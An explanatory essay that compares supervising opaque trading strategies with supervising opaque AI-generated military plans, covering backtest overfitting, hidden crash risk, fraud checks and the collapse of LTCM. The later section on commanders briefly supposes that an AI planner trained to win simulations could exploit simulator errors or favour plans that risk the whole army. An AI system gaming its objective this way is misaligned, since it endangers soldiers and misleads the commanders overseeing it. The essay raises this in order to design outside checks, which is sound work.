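# Supervising trading strategies nobody can explain, and what carries over to opaque military plans

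## What it means to supervise a strategy without understanding it

A quantitative trading strategy is a set of rules by which a computer buys and sells shares, bonds, currencies or other investments. The program uses data such as prices, company accounts and news to estimate which prices are likely to rise or fall, then sends orders to an exchange, sometimes thousands a day. People design the program and decide how much money to commit to it, but seldom approve individual trades. *Inside the Black Box*, a guide to such strategies, divides the work into six parts: research, data, investment selection, portfolio construction, trade execution and risk monitoring. A manager who picks shares by hand also has to do all six.

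Many of the people with a stake in such a strategy can see its results, and perhaps its trades, but not the reason for each trade. For them it is a black-box strategy, but they still supervise it. Before committing money, they check what they can from outside. Afterwards, they limit how much they put at risk, set a loss at which to stop, and keep a way to halt trading immediately. Commanders may one day need similar methods. An AI system could give them an opaque plan, meaning one whose orders are clear but whose reasoning they cannot follow or check, and they would have to decide whether to carry it out and when to abandon it. Finance has decades of experience with a similar problem, some of it ruinous, but it is far from obvious how much of that experience would be useful in a war.

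### Why the logic is hidden

Secrecy is one reason. A pattern in prices stops being profitable once enough other traders know about it, so firms guard their methods even from their own clients. The standard example is Medallion, the main fund of the American firm Renaissance Technologies. From 1988 through 2018 it earned 69% a year before fees and 39% after, according to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box* lists the likely reasons rivals have suggested for these returns: powerful computers, better data, more signals, and close attention to the cost of trading. Knowing these reasons would not let an outsider predict any of the fund's trades.

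A trading program can be so complex that even the firm running it can't follow its logic. The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry* describes how a Renaissance team struggled for months to make money from shares. Then a young programmer noticed that one of the program's half a million lines of code used a fixed value for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, instead of the current one. The team could read the whole program, but they knew the results were poor long before they knew why.

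With machine learning, nobody writes the trading rules. The software adjusts a very large set of numbers until its forecasts fit past data, and those numbers come with no explanation. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Hedge Fund Use of AI Report* (2024) found that the decisions of such systems are difficult, and sometimes impossible, to explain. It drew on information from six hedge funds (lightly regulated private funds, mostly for wealthy and institutional investors), including Renaissance. All six said that humans review their systems and trades, but none defined when a human must step in, and their disclosures to clients did not describe how the reviews are done.

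Trading strategies built with machine learning are also the closest match to opaque military plans. A commander might have every file used to produce such a plan and still be unable to find out why the plan calls for moving a brigade north, whereas a firm that keeps its strategy secret could explain its trades if a court compelled it to.

### Who does the supervising

Investors decide whether to put money into a fund and can withdraw it, usually after a notice period. The firm's own risk managers see every position and can order the traders to shrink or close it. The fund's counterparties are the banks that lend to it and the banks and other firms that enter contracts with it. They hold collateral and can demand more when its value falls. A lender holding a bond as collateral needs to know only what the bond would sell for if the fund failed to pay, not why the fund bought it.

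Exchanges can act fastest. Their kill switches immediately cancel one firm's open orders and block new ones, and their circuit breaker rules halt trading for everyone after a large price move.

Regulators work more slowly and from further away. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission require many hedge funds to register and disclose information about their practices, but Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee staff complained in 2024 that neither had made clear how its rules apply to AI. Bank supervisors have given more detailed guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, covers the models that banks rely on and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace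 Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that it does not apply to generative AI, which produces text or code, or to agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The main official text on the subject therefore excludes the newest systems, which are probably also the hardest to explain. Legislators have noticed a similar gap in trading. *US lawmakers seek clarification on AI-driven trading* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that members of a House committee asked the SEC's chair in June to explain its oversight of AI agents that trade autonomously for retail investors.

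### Five measures and a fund of $100 million

Supervisors who cannot judge the reasons behind a strategy have to judge its numbers. For example, a fund might have $100 million of investors' money, no debts and a volatility of 10%. Volatility is the standard deviation of a strategy's yearly returns, which gives the typical size of its ups and downs. For this fund, a yearly result $10 million above or below the average is not unusual. If returns follow a bell curve, which real returns do only roughly, about two years in three will fall within $10 million of the average.

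Suppose the fund earns 9% in an average year, while short-term government debt, which carries almost no risk, pays 4%. The Sharpe ratio is the average yearly return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility, which here is (9 − 4) / 10 = 0.5. A higher ratio means more reward for the same risk. On the bell-curve assumption, this fund would lose money in about 18 years out of 100 even if nothing were wrong with it. Luck matters even more over shorter periods. The average gain on one trading day is about $36,000 and the ordinary daily swing is about $630,000, so a supervisor can learn very little from a bad day or a bad month.

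Leverage is the assets a fund holds divided by its investors' capital. If the fund borrows $200 million and holds $300 million of assets, its leverage is 3. A 5% fall in those assets now costs $15 million, or 15% of the investors' money, and volatility rises from 10% to 30%. If the fund can borrow at the risk-free rate, the Sharpe ratio stays at 0.5, because leverage multiplies the return above that rate and the volatility by the same factor. An investor who looked only at the Sharpe ratio would miss the debt. Debt on a much larger scale helped bring down the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998.

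Drawdown is the fall in a strategy's value from its highest point so far. If the unleveraged fund grows from $100 million to $120 million and then falls to $102 million, its drawdown is $18 million, or 15%, even though the original investors still have a profit. A drawdown limit is the drawdown, set in advance, at which the supervisor scales back or stops the strategy.

All of these figures rest on mark-to-market, the practice of valuing every position at its current market price. If the fund paid $20 million for bonds that would now sell for $18 million, its accounts show a $2 million loss, even if it has sold nothing and its manager is sure the price will recover. Mark-to-market is useful for supervising a black box mainly because the valuation comes from buyers and sellers outside the fund.

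### What AI planning tools do in 2026

Military staffs plan by drawing up and comparing courses of action, which are alternative ways to carry out a commander's intent. In 2025 the US Air Force tested AI tools for this work at a Las Vegas site of its Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, a training squadron. Seven teams, six of them from industry, supplied the software, and American, Canadian and British operators used it in a simulated battle. Henley reports the Air Force's results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and the Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's options viable and tactically valid. People working without the tools took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

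Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, qualify that comparison in two ways. The 97% figure comes from a single vendor, which had cleaned up the spreadsheets, put the data into a common form and translated the narrative material before running its software. The trial was also a two-week sprint, far from full deployment. One operator described some of the output as "80% solutions", a good start that experienced planners still had to finish. The simulation also could not fully model the weather, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand.

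The word "viable" calls for as much caution as the percentage. A viable plan could work within limits such as fuel, time and available forces, which a competent reader can check, but it might still lose to an enemy trying to defeat it. People can score plans this way only if they can inspect them, so the Nellis figures are evidence that machines draft quickly and well, but not evidence about plans that nobody can follow.

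A successor trial in May 2026 chained together separate tools for categorising incoming information, matching forces to the situation and generating courses of action. An officer quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management experiment* said the team used to take 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking, but completed five or six with the tool. The colonel in charge said the aim was to give the right commander a "menu of decisions".

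The Pentagon has begun to field tools of this kind. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The network does not autonomously select or strike targets, according to the Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its performance is harder to establish. Agent Network is one of seven priority projects, and *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the department missed its own July deadline for initial demonstrations of them and has said nothing about their status since.

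The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, has a much longer record. It combines intelligence from many sources on one map and can rank the aircraft or weapons that might strike a given target by time, distance and fuel. Its language models can help analysts develop courses of action, as CSIS’s *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains. All US combatant commands use it, and Defense One’s *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes its spread into logistics, readiness and budgets. In the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon's AI chief said in Breaking Defense’s *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that the total reached 13,000 in 38 days, which is about one target every four minutes.

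NATO (2026) announced that its own version had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June and was cleared for exercises and missions on the alliance's classified network. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that about 550 people have used it at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre. In Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, the American colonel who runs the programme complains about mid-ranking officers who prefer to keep using PowerPoint.

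All of these tools offer options to human staffs, who choose among them and can in principle ask why one ranks above another. The current worry is that the staffs will stop asking. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes a Chatham House researcher who fears that human approval of targets could become "a mere formality". On the first day of the campaign, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Officials attributed the strike to human error, since the intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base, and it is unclear whether AI played any part. But an officer with minutes to review a target is poorly placed to catch such an error, whatever its source. People who have no time to understand a plan supervise it from outside, much as they would a plan they could not understand at all.

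Militaries do not yet use plans that are beyond human understanding. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity’s Last Order*, predicts that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early engagements of wars after 2030, and that any military which insists on keeping humans involved will lose. The forecast depends on AI that equals or surpasses people at every cognitive task, which Lacey expects by 2035 even on slow assumptions. Military Strategy Magazine treats it as an open question whether AI can exercise strategic judgement at all. If Lacey is right, commanders would face pressure similar to that on an investor with the chance to buy into Medallion, because the results would be so good that the lack of an explanation would seem acceptable.

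### What stopping rules need in order to work

Under a stopping rule, the supervisor cuts a strategy back or closes it when its losses reach a set point. In finance, these rules depend on five conditions that hold so routinely in markets that practitioners rarely mention them. It is uncertain whether any of them would hold in a war.

1. There is a fair score at short intervals. The $100 million fund can learn its value every evening, from prices that its manager does not set.

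2. The strategy makes many similar bets. Suppose that each bet wins or loses the same amount and wins 51% of the time. One bet loses 49 times in 100, so a loss is almost no evidence against the strategy. After 100 independent bets the chance of being behind is still about 38%. After 10,000 it is about 2%, and a supervisor who finds the strategy behind at that point has good reason to think that something has broken.

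3. The supervisor can cut the stake by degrees. A worried investor can halve the $100 million and watch the strategy run on with $50 million. If the losses turn out to be bad luck, the investor has given up only half of the recovery.

4. The fund can get out at bearable cost. Closing its positions means paying commissions and accepting the lower prices that a hurried seller gets. If that comes to 1%, the exit cost is $1 million on top of whatever the fund has already lost. After that the losses end, because nobody pursues a fund that has sold everything.

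5. An outside authority can halt everyone. A trader may be afraid to stop while rivals carry on. When an exchange suspends the whole market, as American exchanges do after a steep enough fall in share prices, they all stop at the same moment and none of them gains by it.

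## Checking a strategy from outside before committing to it

An investor considering a black-box strategy usually begins with its past returns. A good record can come from skill or luck, and the standard way to tell them apart is to estimate how often luck alone would produce one as good.

### How long a record has to be

A strategy's average return over T years is only an estimate of what it will earn in the long run, and the typical error in that estimate is the annual volatility divided by √T. Dividing the average return above the risk-free rate by this error gives a test statistic equal to the Sharpe ratio times √T. If the strategy involves no skill, so that its true Sharpe ratio is zero, the statistic will be more than 1.96 away from zero only about one time in 20. By convention, statisticians stop treating luck as a good explanation beyond that point.

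A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 takes about 4 years to reach 1.96, because 1.96² is 3.84. The $100 million fund, with a ratio of 0.5, takes about 15 years. These figures are optimistic because they assume that luck neither helps nor hurts. If the fund's true ratio is 0.5, its statistic still has an even chance of being below 1.96 after 15 years. The fund would need about 31 years to have an 80% chance of passing.

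Using daily returns instead of yearly ones does not shorten the wait. Over a shorter period, the average gain falls in proportion to the time, but volatility falls only with the square root of the time, so a year of daily returns gives the same test statistic as one yearly return. The formula also assumes that the strategy stays the same. If a firm retrains its software every January, the earlier returns partly reflect a different strategy.

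### The best of many backtests

A new strategy has no record, so its developers offer a backtest, which calculates what its rules would have earned at past prices. A computer can produce 15 years of backtested results in minutes. It can also test thousands of versions of the rules, and the developers may show investors only the best one. Rules chosen this way tend to fit accidents in the old data that will not recur, a problem called overfitting.

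Even a few attempts can produce an impressive result. In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) calculated how good the best of a group of funds would look if none had any skill and each had a true Sharpe ratio of zero. The best of 5 funds averages a ratio of 1.16, and the best of 30 averages 2.04. Lo was writing about databases that leave out failed funds, but the arithmetic is the same for backtests. A developer who tries 30 worthless rules on a year of prices can expect the best to exceed 1.96. Using more years of prices lowers the best rule's Sharpe ratio but leaves its test statistic at 2.04.

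The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable risk of a mistake by the number of candidates. Foster, Stine and Young (2011), in *A Markov Test for Alpha*, applied it to Berkshire Hathaway, an American company known for its high stock returns. Considered alone, its record from 1976 to 2010 had a probability of less than 0.001 of being matched by luck. But they had picked Berkshire because it had done well. If it was the best of 500 stocks, the corrected probability is 0.475, which is too high for the record to be evidence of skill.

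To make the same correction for a backtest, an investor has to know how many versions the developers tried. The developers may not have kept count, and machine-learning software adjusts itself so many times that the count means little. A better check is to test the strategy on prices the developers never had. Some investors hold back part of the data for this purpose. Without held-back data, an investor has to wait for new prices and again needs years of results.

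### Good records that end in ruin

Even a long and genuine record can mislead. Lo showed this with an invented hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners, which sold insurance against stock market falls in the form of put options, contracts that pay their owner if an index is below a set level on a set date. Each month the fund sold puts on the S&P 500 that lasted up to three months and paid out only if the index dropped by more than about 7%.

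Lo calculated what this fund would have earned at actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999, starting with $10 million. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.94, against 0.98 for the index. It returned more than 2,700% in total and lost money in only 6 of the 96 months, while the index fell in 36. Its test statistic would have been about 5.5, far above 1.96. Yet the manager needed no skill, because anyone with enough collateral can sell puts.

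The fund's opening trade shows how much danger it was in. In December 1991, with the index at 387, it sold 2,300 put contracts, each requiring it to pay $100 for every point the index fell below 360. If the index had then dropped 20%, as it did on one day in October 1987, the fund would have owed about $11.6 million, more than its capital and the proceeds from the puts combined. Nothing so bad happened in the 1990s. The fund lost almost a third of its value in August and September 1998, but recovered the loss in the next two months and ended the year up 87%. An investor in 1999 might well have concluded that it had proved itself in a crisis.

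Anyone who could see the fund's positions could do the same calculation. But Lo described a second fund that sold no options. It held shares and cash, buying more of a share as its price fell and selling as the price rose. It chose the amounts so that its gains and losses matched those from selling puts. Its weekly holdings looked like those of an ordinary bargain hunter. To see the danger, an investor would have to know how the program would trade in a crash.

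Past data are little help in estimating the risk of such a crash. Lo calculated that if a disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year, it takes 475 years of data to estimate that chance with a standard error of one percentage point. An investor can learn more by running the program on invented prices that include a crash and seeing what it buys and sells. This works even if nobody understands the program, but the firm has to allow it.

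Foster and Young (2007) proved in *The Hedge Fund Game* that a manager with no skill can imitate almost any good record. In their example, a manager named Oz starts a fund with $100 million. He sells 111 options at the fair price of $100,000 each, and every option pays $1 million if the same event, which has a 10% chance, happens within the year. The fund now has about $111 million, enough to pay every buyer, and Oz puts it all into government debt yielding 4%. There is a 90% chance that the event does not happen and the fund ends the year with $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. Otherwise it pays out $111 million and the investors are left with $4.5 million. The fund has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting through five years without a crash. With the usual fees, 2% of the money each year and 20% of the profits above a benchmark, Oz can expect to make more than $19 million over the five years.

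The proof extends the trick to any target return. To grow by a factor of x relative to the market in one year, the manager sells enough options that the fund hits the target with probability 1/x and otherwise loses everything. The average gain over the market is zero, which is why no skill is needed. Over several years the probabilities multiply, so the chance of beating the market by 3% a year for ten years is 1/1.03¹⁰, or 74%. Reporting returns daily instead of yearly does not change this chance. Foster and Young give these figures for the chance that a faked record survives:

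| Yearly return above the market | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

A drawdown limit would not protect these investors, because the first loss is total.

Changing how managers are paid does not solve the problem either. Suppose a manager must deposit $10 million for ten years and forfeits it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager who reliably beats the safe rate by 3% a year could invest that $10 million privately and end up $3.44 million ahead of what the safe rate would earn, so the job has to pay more than that to attract them. An unskilled manager who fakes the same returns has a 74.4% chance of collecting the pay and a 25.6% chance of losing the deposit. If the pay is exactly $3.44 million, the expected gain and the expected loss are both $2.56 million, so any higher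 pay attracts both managers. A deposit might still deter unskilled managers who dislike risk, but *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, the published version of the work, concludes that no pay scheme can separate the skilled from the unskilled based on returns alone. Postponing or reclaiming bonuses will not separate them unless managers also reveal their positions and strategies.

Foster, Stine and Young found a test that this kind of faking cannot beat, but it is very demanding. Someone without skill has at most a 1-in-20 chance of multiplying a fund's value by 20 relative to the market, so growth of that size is good evidence of skill. A fund that steadily beats the market by 5% a year needs 61 years to get there. A refinement of the test, which recalculates the returns with different amounts of borrowing, can detect skill sooner. By comparison, the ordinary test gave a statistic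 of 17 to a fake fund that Foster and colleagues built, against 3.9 for Berkshire Hathaway. The fake fund held the S&P 500 and added 2% every six months, with a 1-in-51 chance of ruin each time.

### Checking that the trades and the assets exist

A manager can fake returns even more easily by inventing them. Bernard Madoff, a New York broker and former chairman of the NASDAQ stock market, told clients that he bought shares in large American companies and protected them with put options on the S&P 100 index. He said he paid for the puts largely by selling call options, which pay out when an index rises above a set level. In fact he was running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays existing clients with new clients' deposits. It collapsed in December 2008, and a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison.

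Madoff's record looked more convincing because it was so long. Bernard and Boyle (2009), in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, studied Fairfield Sentry, a fund that passed its clients' money to Madoff. From December 1990 to October 2008, the fund reported an average return of 10.59% a year and a Sharpe ratio of 2.47, which over that many years gives a test statistic above 10. When they simulated the strategy Madoff claimed to follow, its volatility was more than four times what the fund had reported. They could make this comparison only because Madoff had described his method, so the same check can't be run on a strategy whose logic is entirely hidden.

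Outsiders could also check whether Madoff could have made the trades at all. In *Testimony of Harry Markopolos, CFA, CFE* (2009), Markopolos told Congress that his employer, a rival firm, had asked him to copy Madoff's strategy. He looked up the number of S&P 100 options in the Wall Street Journal and found that too few existed for Madoff to be doing what he claimed. The check took less than 30 minutes. Markopolos sent his analysis to the SEC in May 2000. In 2003 a hedge fund manager told the SEC, in a complaint reported by Hedgeweek, that Madoff claimed to trade $8 billion to $10 billion of options but that some of the largest brokers had seen no sign of it.

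A manager can usually offer an explanation for missing trades. Options can change hands off an exchange, and Madoff eventually told SEC examiners that he had stopped using them. Missing assets are harder to explain. Investors can require an independent custodian, usually a bank, to hold a fund's shares and confirm what is there. Madoff's firm held its clients' assets itself and wrote their statements.

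The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) describes two examinations, in 2004 and 2005, that failed to find the fraud. One team drafted a letter asking an industry regulator for Madoff's trading data but never sent it. A supervisor on the other team told examiners not to contact the funds that invested with Madoff, partly for fear of a lawsuit. Consultants later obtained the records of the depository that tracks ownership of American shares. On 26 January 2005, Madoff's firm held 90,200 shares in 14 large companies there. Its statements to just one fund, Fairfield Sentry, showed 35,682,300 shares in the same companies, almost 400 times as many. The consultants could not verify his options trading because their data were incomplete, but the share count alone should have exposed him.

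These checks would not have caught Capital Decimation Partners, because its trades were feasible and its assets would have been where it said they were. An investor has to check for hidden crash risk separately from checking for invented trades.

### Controlling who can change the program

Checking a program before investing is of little use if somebody can change it afterwards. Two Sigma, a New York firm that invests with computer models, knew by March 2019 that its models had weaknesses that could reduce clients' returns, including that staff could alter models in use without approval. According to the SEC (2025), which settled charges against the firm in January 2025, Two Sigma did not address the problems until August 2023. In the meantime, an employee made unauthorised changes to 14 models, which led the firm to make investments for clients that it would not otherwise have made.

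Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalties also covered a separate matter, the wording of its agreements with departing staff. The SEC faulted the firm for leaving a known weakness in place for more than four years, having no adequate written procedures for it, and failing to supervise the employee, rather than for having bad models.

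An outsider can check for this kind of failure without knowing anything about finance. The firm can give an auditor a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code computed from its files that changes if anyone alters a single character. The auditor can compare it with the fingerprint of the program actually trading. If the software retrains itself on new data, its fingerprint will change with every update, so the firm also needs a log of who authorised each update and what data it used.

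### What a commander could check

A new AI planning system would have almost no record in war. If its plans succeeded 60% of the time and human planners' plans succeeded 50%, telling the two apart at the 1.96 standard would take about 96 independent operations against similar opposition. Convoy schedules and other routine tasks might supply that many within months. Major offensives are too rare, and the enemy and the software would both change between them.

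Militaries therefore have to rely on simulations, much as developers of new trading strategies rely on backtests. A simulator can run the same battle a million times and include disasters that have never happened. But every run uses the same assumptions about how the enemy fights and how well weapons work, while a backtest at least uses prices that real buyers and sellers agreed on. If an AI system generates 10,000 plans and recommends the one that scores best, part of that plan's score will probably come from errors in the simulator. In the Nellis trial, for example, the simulation could not fully model the weather, and software tuned in such a simulator might favour plans that need clear skies.

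Commanders can check for overfitting as investors do, by testing the plan on something that wasn't used to develop it. They could try it in a second simulator, built by people who had no part in the first, or against officers who play the enemy and are free to make moves the software did not account for. If the plan does much worse, it was probably overfitted. Good results are stronger evidence than success in the first simulator alone, but the officers and the people who built both simulators may share mistaken beliefs about the enemy.

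A plan can also resemble Capital Decimation Partners. It might win most battles by committing every reserve on the first day, or by threatening something that the enemy would use nuclear weapons to defend. Developers can produce such a plan without intending to. If they train a system to win as many simulated battles as possible, and count the loss of a skirmish and the loss of an army equally, the training will favour plans that risk the army for a slightly better chance of winning. A commander who cannot follow the reasoning can still check what forces would be left in the worst simulated outcomes, not just the average. The first day's orders may look cautious even if later ones would not, as with the weekly holdings of Lo's second fund, so the staff should also feed the system reports of a battle going badly and see what it orders next.

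Feasibility checks carry over to war much better. Suppose a plan sends a brigade north and needs a million litres of fuel delivered over two days. If the force has 40 tanker trucks that each carry 10,000 litres and can make one trip a day, they will deliver 800,000 litres, and the brigade will run short. A logistics officer can work this out without knowing why the brigade should go north. The same kind of check works for trucks, bridges, flying hours and ammunition stocks. When time is short, a simple conventional program can do the sums in seconds.

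The figures should come from the units and depots that hold the supplies, for the same reason that investors want an independent custodian. If the planning system also keeps the inventory, an error in its data can make an impossible plan look feasible. However, commanders can arrange independent counts only for their own side. They have no such record of where the enemy's forces are, and the enemy will try to mislead anyone who looks.

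Controls on software changes should carry over to military planning almost unaltered. Before acting on a plan, a commander's staff can confirm that the military tested the version of the system that produced it, and check who has changed its settings or data since. This precaution matters more in war, because an enemy who gained access could make deliberate changes. Staff are also under more pressure to skip it, since a new enemy jammer or missile may require an update within hours. A sensible compromise would be to allow urgent updates only with the approval of someone who did not write them, and to keep the last tested version ready so that staff can compare the two versions' plans.

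## Capping the stake: the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management

Advance checks will miss some bad strategies, so investors and lenders also limit how much they can lose on any one strategy. They can set these limits without knowing how the strategy works. In 1998 nearly every limit on the American hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) proved too loose or too narrow, and the firms that had dealt with it had to rescue it to protect themselves.

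### Limits that need no knowledge of the strategy

A position limit caps the size of a single holding. If the $100 million fund may put no more than 5% of its capital into one company's shares, that company's bankruptcy can cost it at most $5 million. Supervisors can also set position limits relative to the size of the market, because a fund that owns a large part of a bond issue may not find buyers for all of it.

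A leverage limit caps how much a fund can borrow relative to its capital. At a leverage (assets divided by capital) of L, a fall of 1/L in the value of the assets wipes out the capital, which means a fall of 50% at a leverage of 2, 10% at 10 and 4% at 25. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the official American inquiry, reports that mutual funds, which sell to the general public, could not at the time have debt above a third of their assets, a leverage of 1.5. Hedge funds had no such limit and could borrow as much as lenders would give them.

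Lenders can limit leverage indirectly by demanding initial margin, the part of a purchase that the borrower must cover with its own money. If a bank will lend a fund $95 against a $100 bond, the fund has to provide the other $5, so it can't buy more than 20 times its capital. If the bank lends the full $100, there is no limit.

Finally, a lender can cap its exposure to one borrower. A bank with $10 billion of capital might risk no more than $200 million on any one hedge fund, so a fund's failure would cost it at most 2% of its capital. Banks also set limits for each type of contract and for hedge funds as a group.

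### How the fund grew and nearly failed

LTCM opened in early 1994. Its partners included well-known traders and two economists, Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the Nobel prize in 1997. Much of its business was convergence trading. Suppose two government bonds are almost identical, but one sells for $100 and the other for $99. The fund buys the cheaper bond, borrows the more expensive one and sells it. If the two prices become equal, it makes about $1, whether bond prices in general have risen or fallen. With leverage of 25, that 1% profit comes to about 25% of the fund's capital, before the cost of borrowing.

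After fees, the fund returned about 40% in both 1995 and 1996 and slightly less than 20% in 1997. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to its investors, which cut its capital from about $7.5 billion to $4.8 billion, but it apparently kept its positions as large as before, with $129 billion of assets. Its leverage therefore rose from about 17 to about 27, and the fall in assets that would wipe out its capital shrank from 5.8% to 3.7%. The payout reduced the risk to the investors who received it and increased the risk to the lenders, but a bank that looked only at its own contracts with LTCM would have seen no change.

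On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors around the world sold risky assets and bought the safest and most easily traded ones, so the price gaps that LTCM expected to narrow grew wider. The fund's capital had already fallen to $4.1 billion by the end of July. The fund lost another $1.8 billion in August, which left $2.3 billion.

The usual figure for LTCM's leverage, 25 to 1, is the $125 billion of assets it held at the end of August divided by the $4.8 billion of capital it had in January. But losses raise a fund's leverage even when it borrows nothing more. By the end of August LTCM had only $2.3 billion of capital left, so its actual leverage was about 54 to 1, and a further fall of less than 2% in the value of its assets, rather than the 4% implied by the usual figure, would have wiped out that capital.

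To get back to 25 to 1, LTCM would have had to sell more than half of its assets, about $67 billion, when few firms wanted to buy. Its positions were so large that it struggled to sell even some of them. Any leverage limit that a fund hits only after its losses start will force it to sell at the worst time, so supervisors need to enforce the limit while the fund is still making money and can still reduce its positions.

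By 21 September the fund was running out of cash. Its counterparties were demanding as much collateral as they could get, and many wanted to value its positions at what they would fetch in a forced sale. It might have defaulted as early as 23 September. LTCM estimated that its 17 largest counterparties would then lose a total of $3 billion to $5 billion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York invited the main firms to meet at its offices, but put in no money. After a separate offer to buy the portfolio fell through, fourteen firms agreed to invest about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund and control of its operations. By then LTCM had lost almost 90% of the capital it had in January, according to GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), an inquiry by Congress's auditors.

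### Why each outside check failed

Almost everyone who dealt with LTCM knew little about its trading positions. Its balance sheets and income statements showed investors and lenders how much it owned and owed, but not what kinds of bets it had made or how concentrated they were. Investors could have refused to accept so little information, but according to the Working Group they put up with it because of the partners' reputations, the fund's impressive record and the chance to profit from the connection.

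The partners also said the fund was about as risky as owning the S&P 500 without borrowing. The index had an annual volatility of about 13% in the mid-1990s, so a typical monthly swing on the fund's $4.1 billion of capital would have been about $155 million. In August 1998 the fund lost more than 11 times that amount. Its four years of good results could not have exposed the error, because nothing like that month had happened during them.

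Each lender limited its own dealings with LTCM, but nobody limited the total. About 75 firms had lent to the fund against government bonds or borrowed such bonds from it, and about 50 had private derivatives contracts with it. If each of the 75 had set a limit of $1.5 billion, the fund could have borrowed $112.5 billion without exceeding any limit. A bank could see its own contracts and the fund's published totals, but it could not tell whether 40 other banks held the same bet and would try to close it on the same day.

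GAO put more of the blame on carelessness. It found that lenders had failed to enforce their own standards, partly because they trusted the partners' reputations and partly because they were competing for the fund's business. LTCM negotiated zero initial margin on some trades. The two explanations point to different remedies. Even if each bank had enforced its dollar limit more strictly, the fund's total borrowing would have been uncapped, because it could have gone to another bank. A margin requirement would have worked better, since every purchase would have used some of the fund's own capital. With a 5% margin on everything it owned, its $4.8 billion of capital could have supported no more than $96 billion of assets, however many lenders it had. But competition makes such a rule hard to keep, because a bank that insists on margin may lose the customer to one that does not.

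Most lenders collected collateral to cover whatever LTCM currently owed them, and many recalculated the amount daily. Suppose a contract has moved $10 million in a bank's favour and the fund has posted $10 million. If the fund defaults, the price may move a further $8 million before the bank can replace the contract with another firm, and the collateral does not cover that loss. The loss would be small in calm markets, but if LTCM had defaulted, dozens of firms would have tried to replace similar contracts at once, pushing prices against all of them. Few lenders had asked for extra collateral to cover this risk.

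Demands for collateral also made the fund more likely to fail, because each one protected one lender by taking cash that LTCM needed to meet the next. A lender that relied on collateral was assuming that the fund could always post more, but the fund was least likely to be able to do so when the lender most needed it.

The variety of LTCM's trades also protected it less than it seemed to. The fund had more than 60,000 trades on its books, spread over bonds, shares and derivatives in North America, Europe and Asia. But most of its risk came from one general bet, that the extra return investors demand for holding risky or hard-to-sell assets would shrink. When investors became frightened in August, that extra return grew almost everywhere.

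A portfolio's risk depends heavily on whether its positions move together. Suppose a fund holds 100 positions, each with a typical yearly swing of $10 million. If they are independent, gains and losses mostly cancel, and the typical swing of the whole portfolio is $100 million. If they all move as one, it is $1 billion. With a correlation of only 0.2 between every pair, it is about $456 million. A risk manager who sets limits using a near-zero correlation estimated from quiet years will therefore allow more than four times the intended risk if the correlation turns out to be 0.2.

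Regulators did not see the danger either. GAO found that they examined banks and securities firms one by one and believed lenders were limiting hedge funds' borrowing. Regulators discovered how weak those controls were only when they examined the lenders after LTCM's near-collapse.

### What the inquiry recommended and what supervisors see now

The Working Group recommended that large hedge funds publish quarterly reports that include measures of risk, and that public companies disclose their exposure to heavily indebted financial institutions. It also wanted banks to estimate how much they could lose if a borrower failed in a falling market, and to use those estimates when setting their limits.

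It did not recommend a legal cap on hedge funds' leverage. A simple ratio of assets to capital treats a safe government bond and a speculative share alike, so a capped fund might buy riskier assets or switch to derivatives that barely show on its balance sheet. Figures for other firms support this objection. GAO put LTCM's leverage at 28, below Goldman Sachs at 34 and Merrill Lynch at 30. The SEC said such firms held less volatile assets and had other sources of income and funding. But high leverage was risky for them too. Lehman Brothers, which had the same ratio as LTCM, went bankrupt ten years later.

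Regulators now know more than they did in 1998, because advisers to many hedge funds report the funds' borrowing and positions to the SEC on Form PF. The information arrives late, however. The Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, from May 2026, found leverage close to its highest recorded level, but its most recent comprehensive figures were for the third quarter of 2025. Regulators adopted a more detailed version of the form in 2024, but Morrison Foerster's *Form PF Amendments Compliance Date Extension* (2026) explains that they have postponed it until July 2027 while they consider dropping parts of it.

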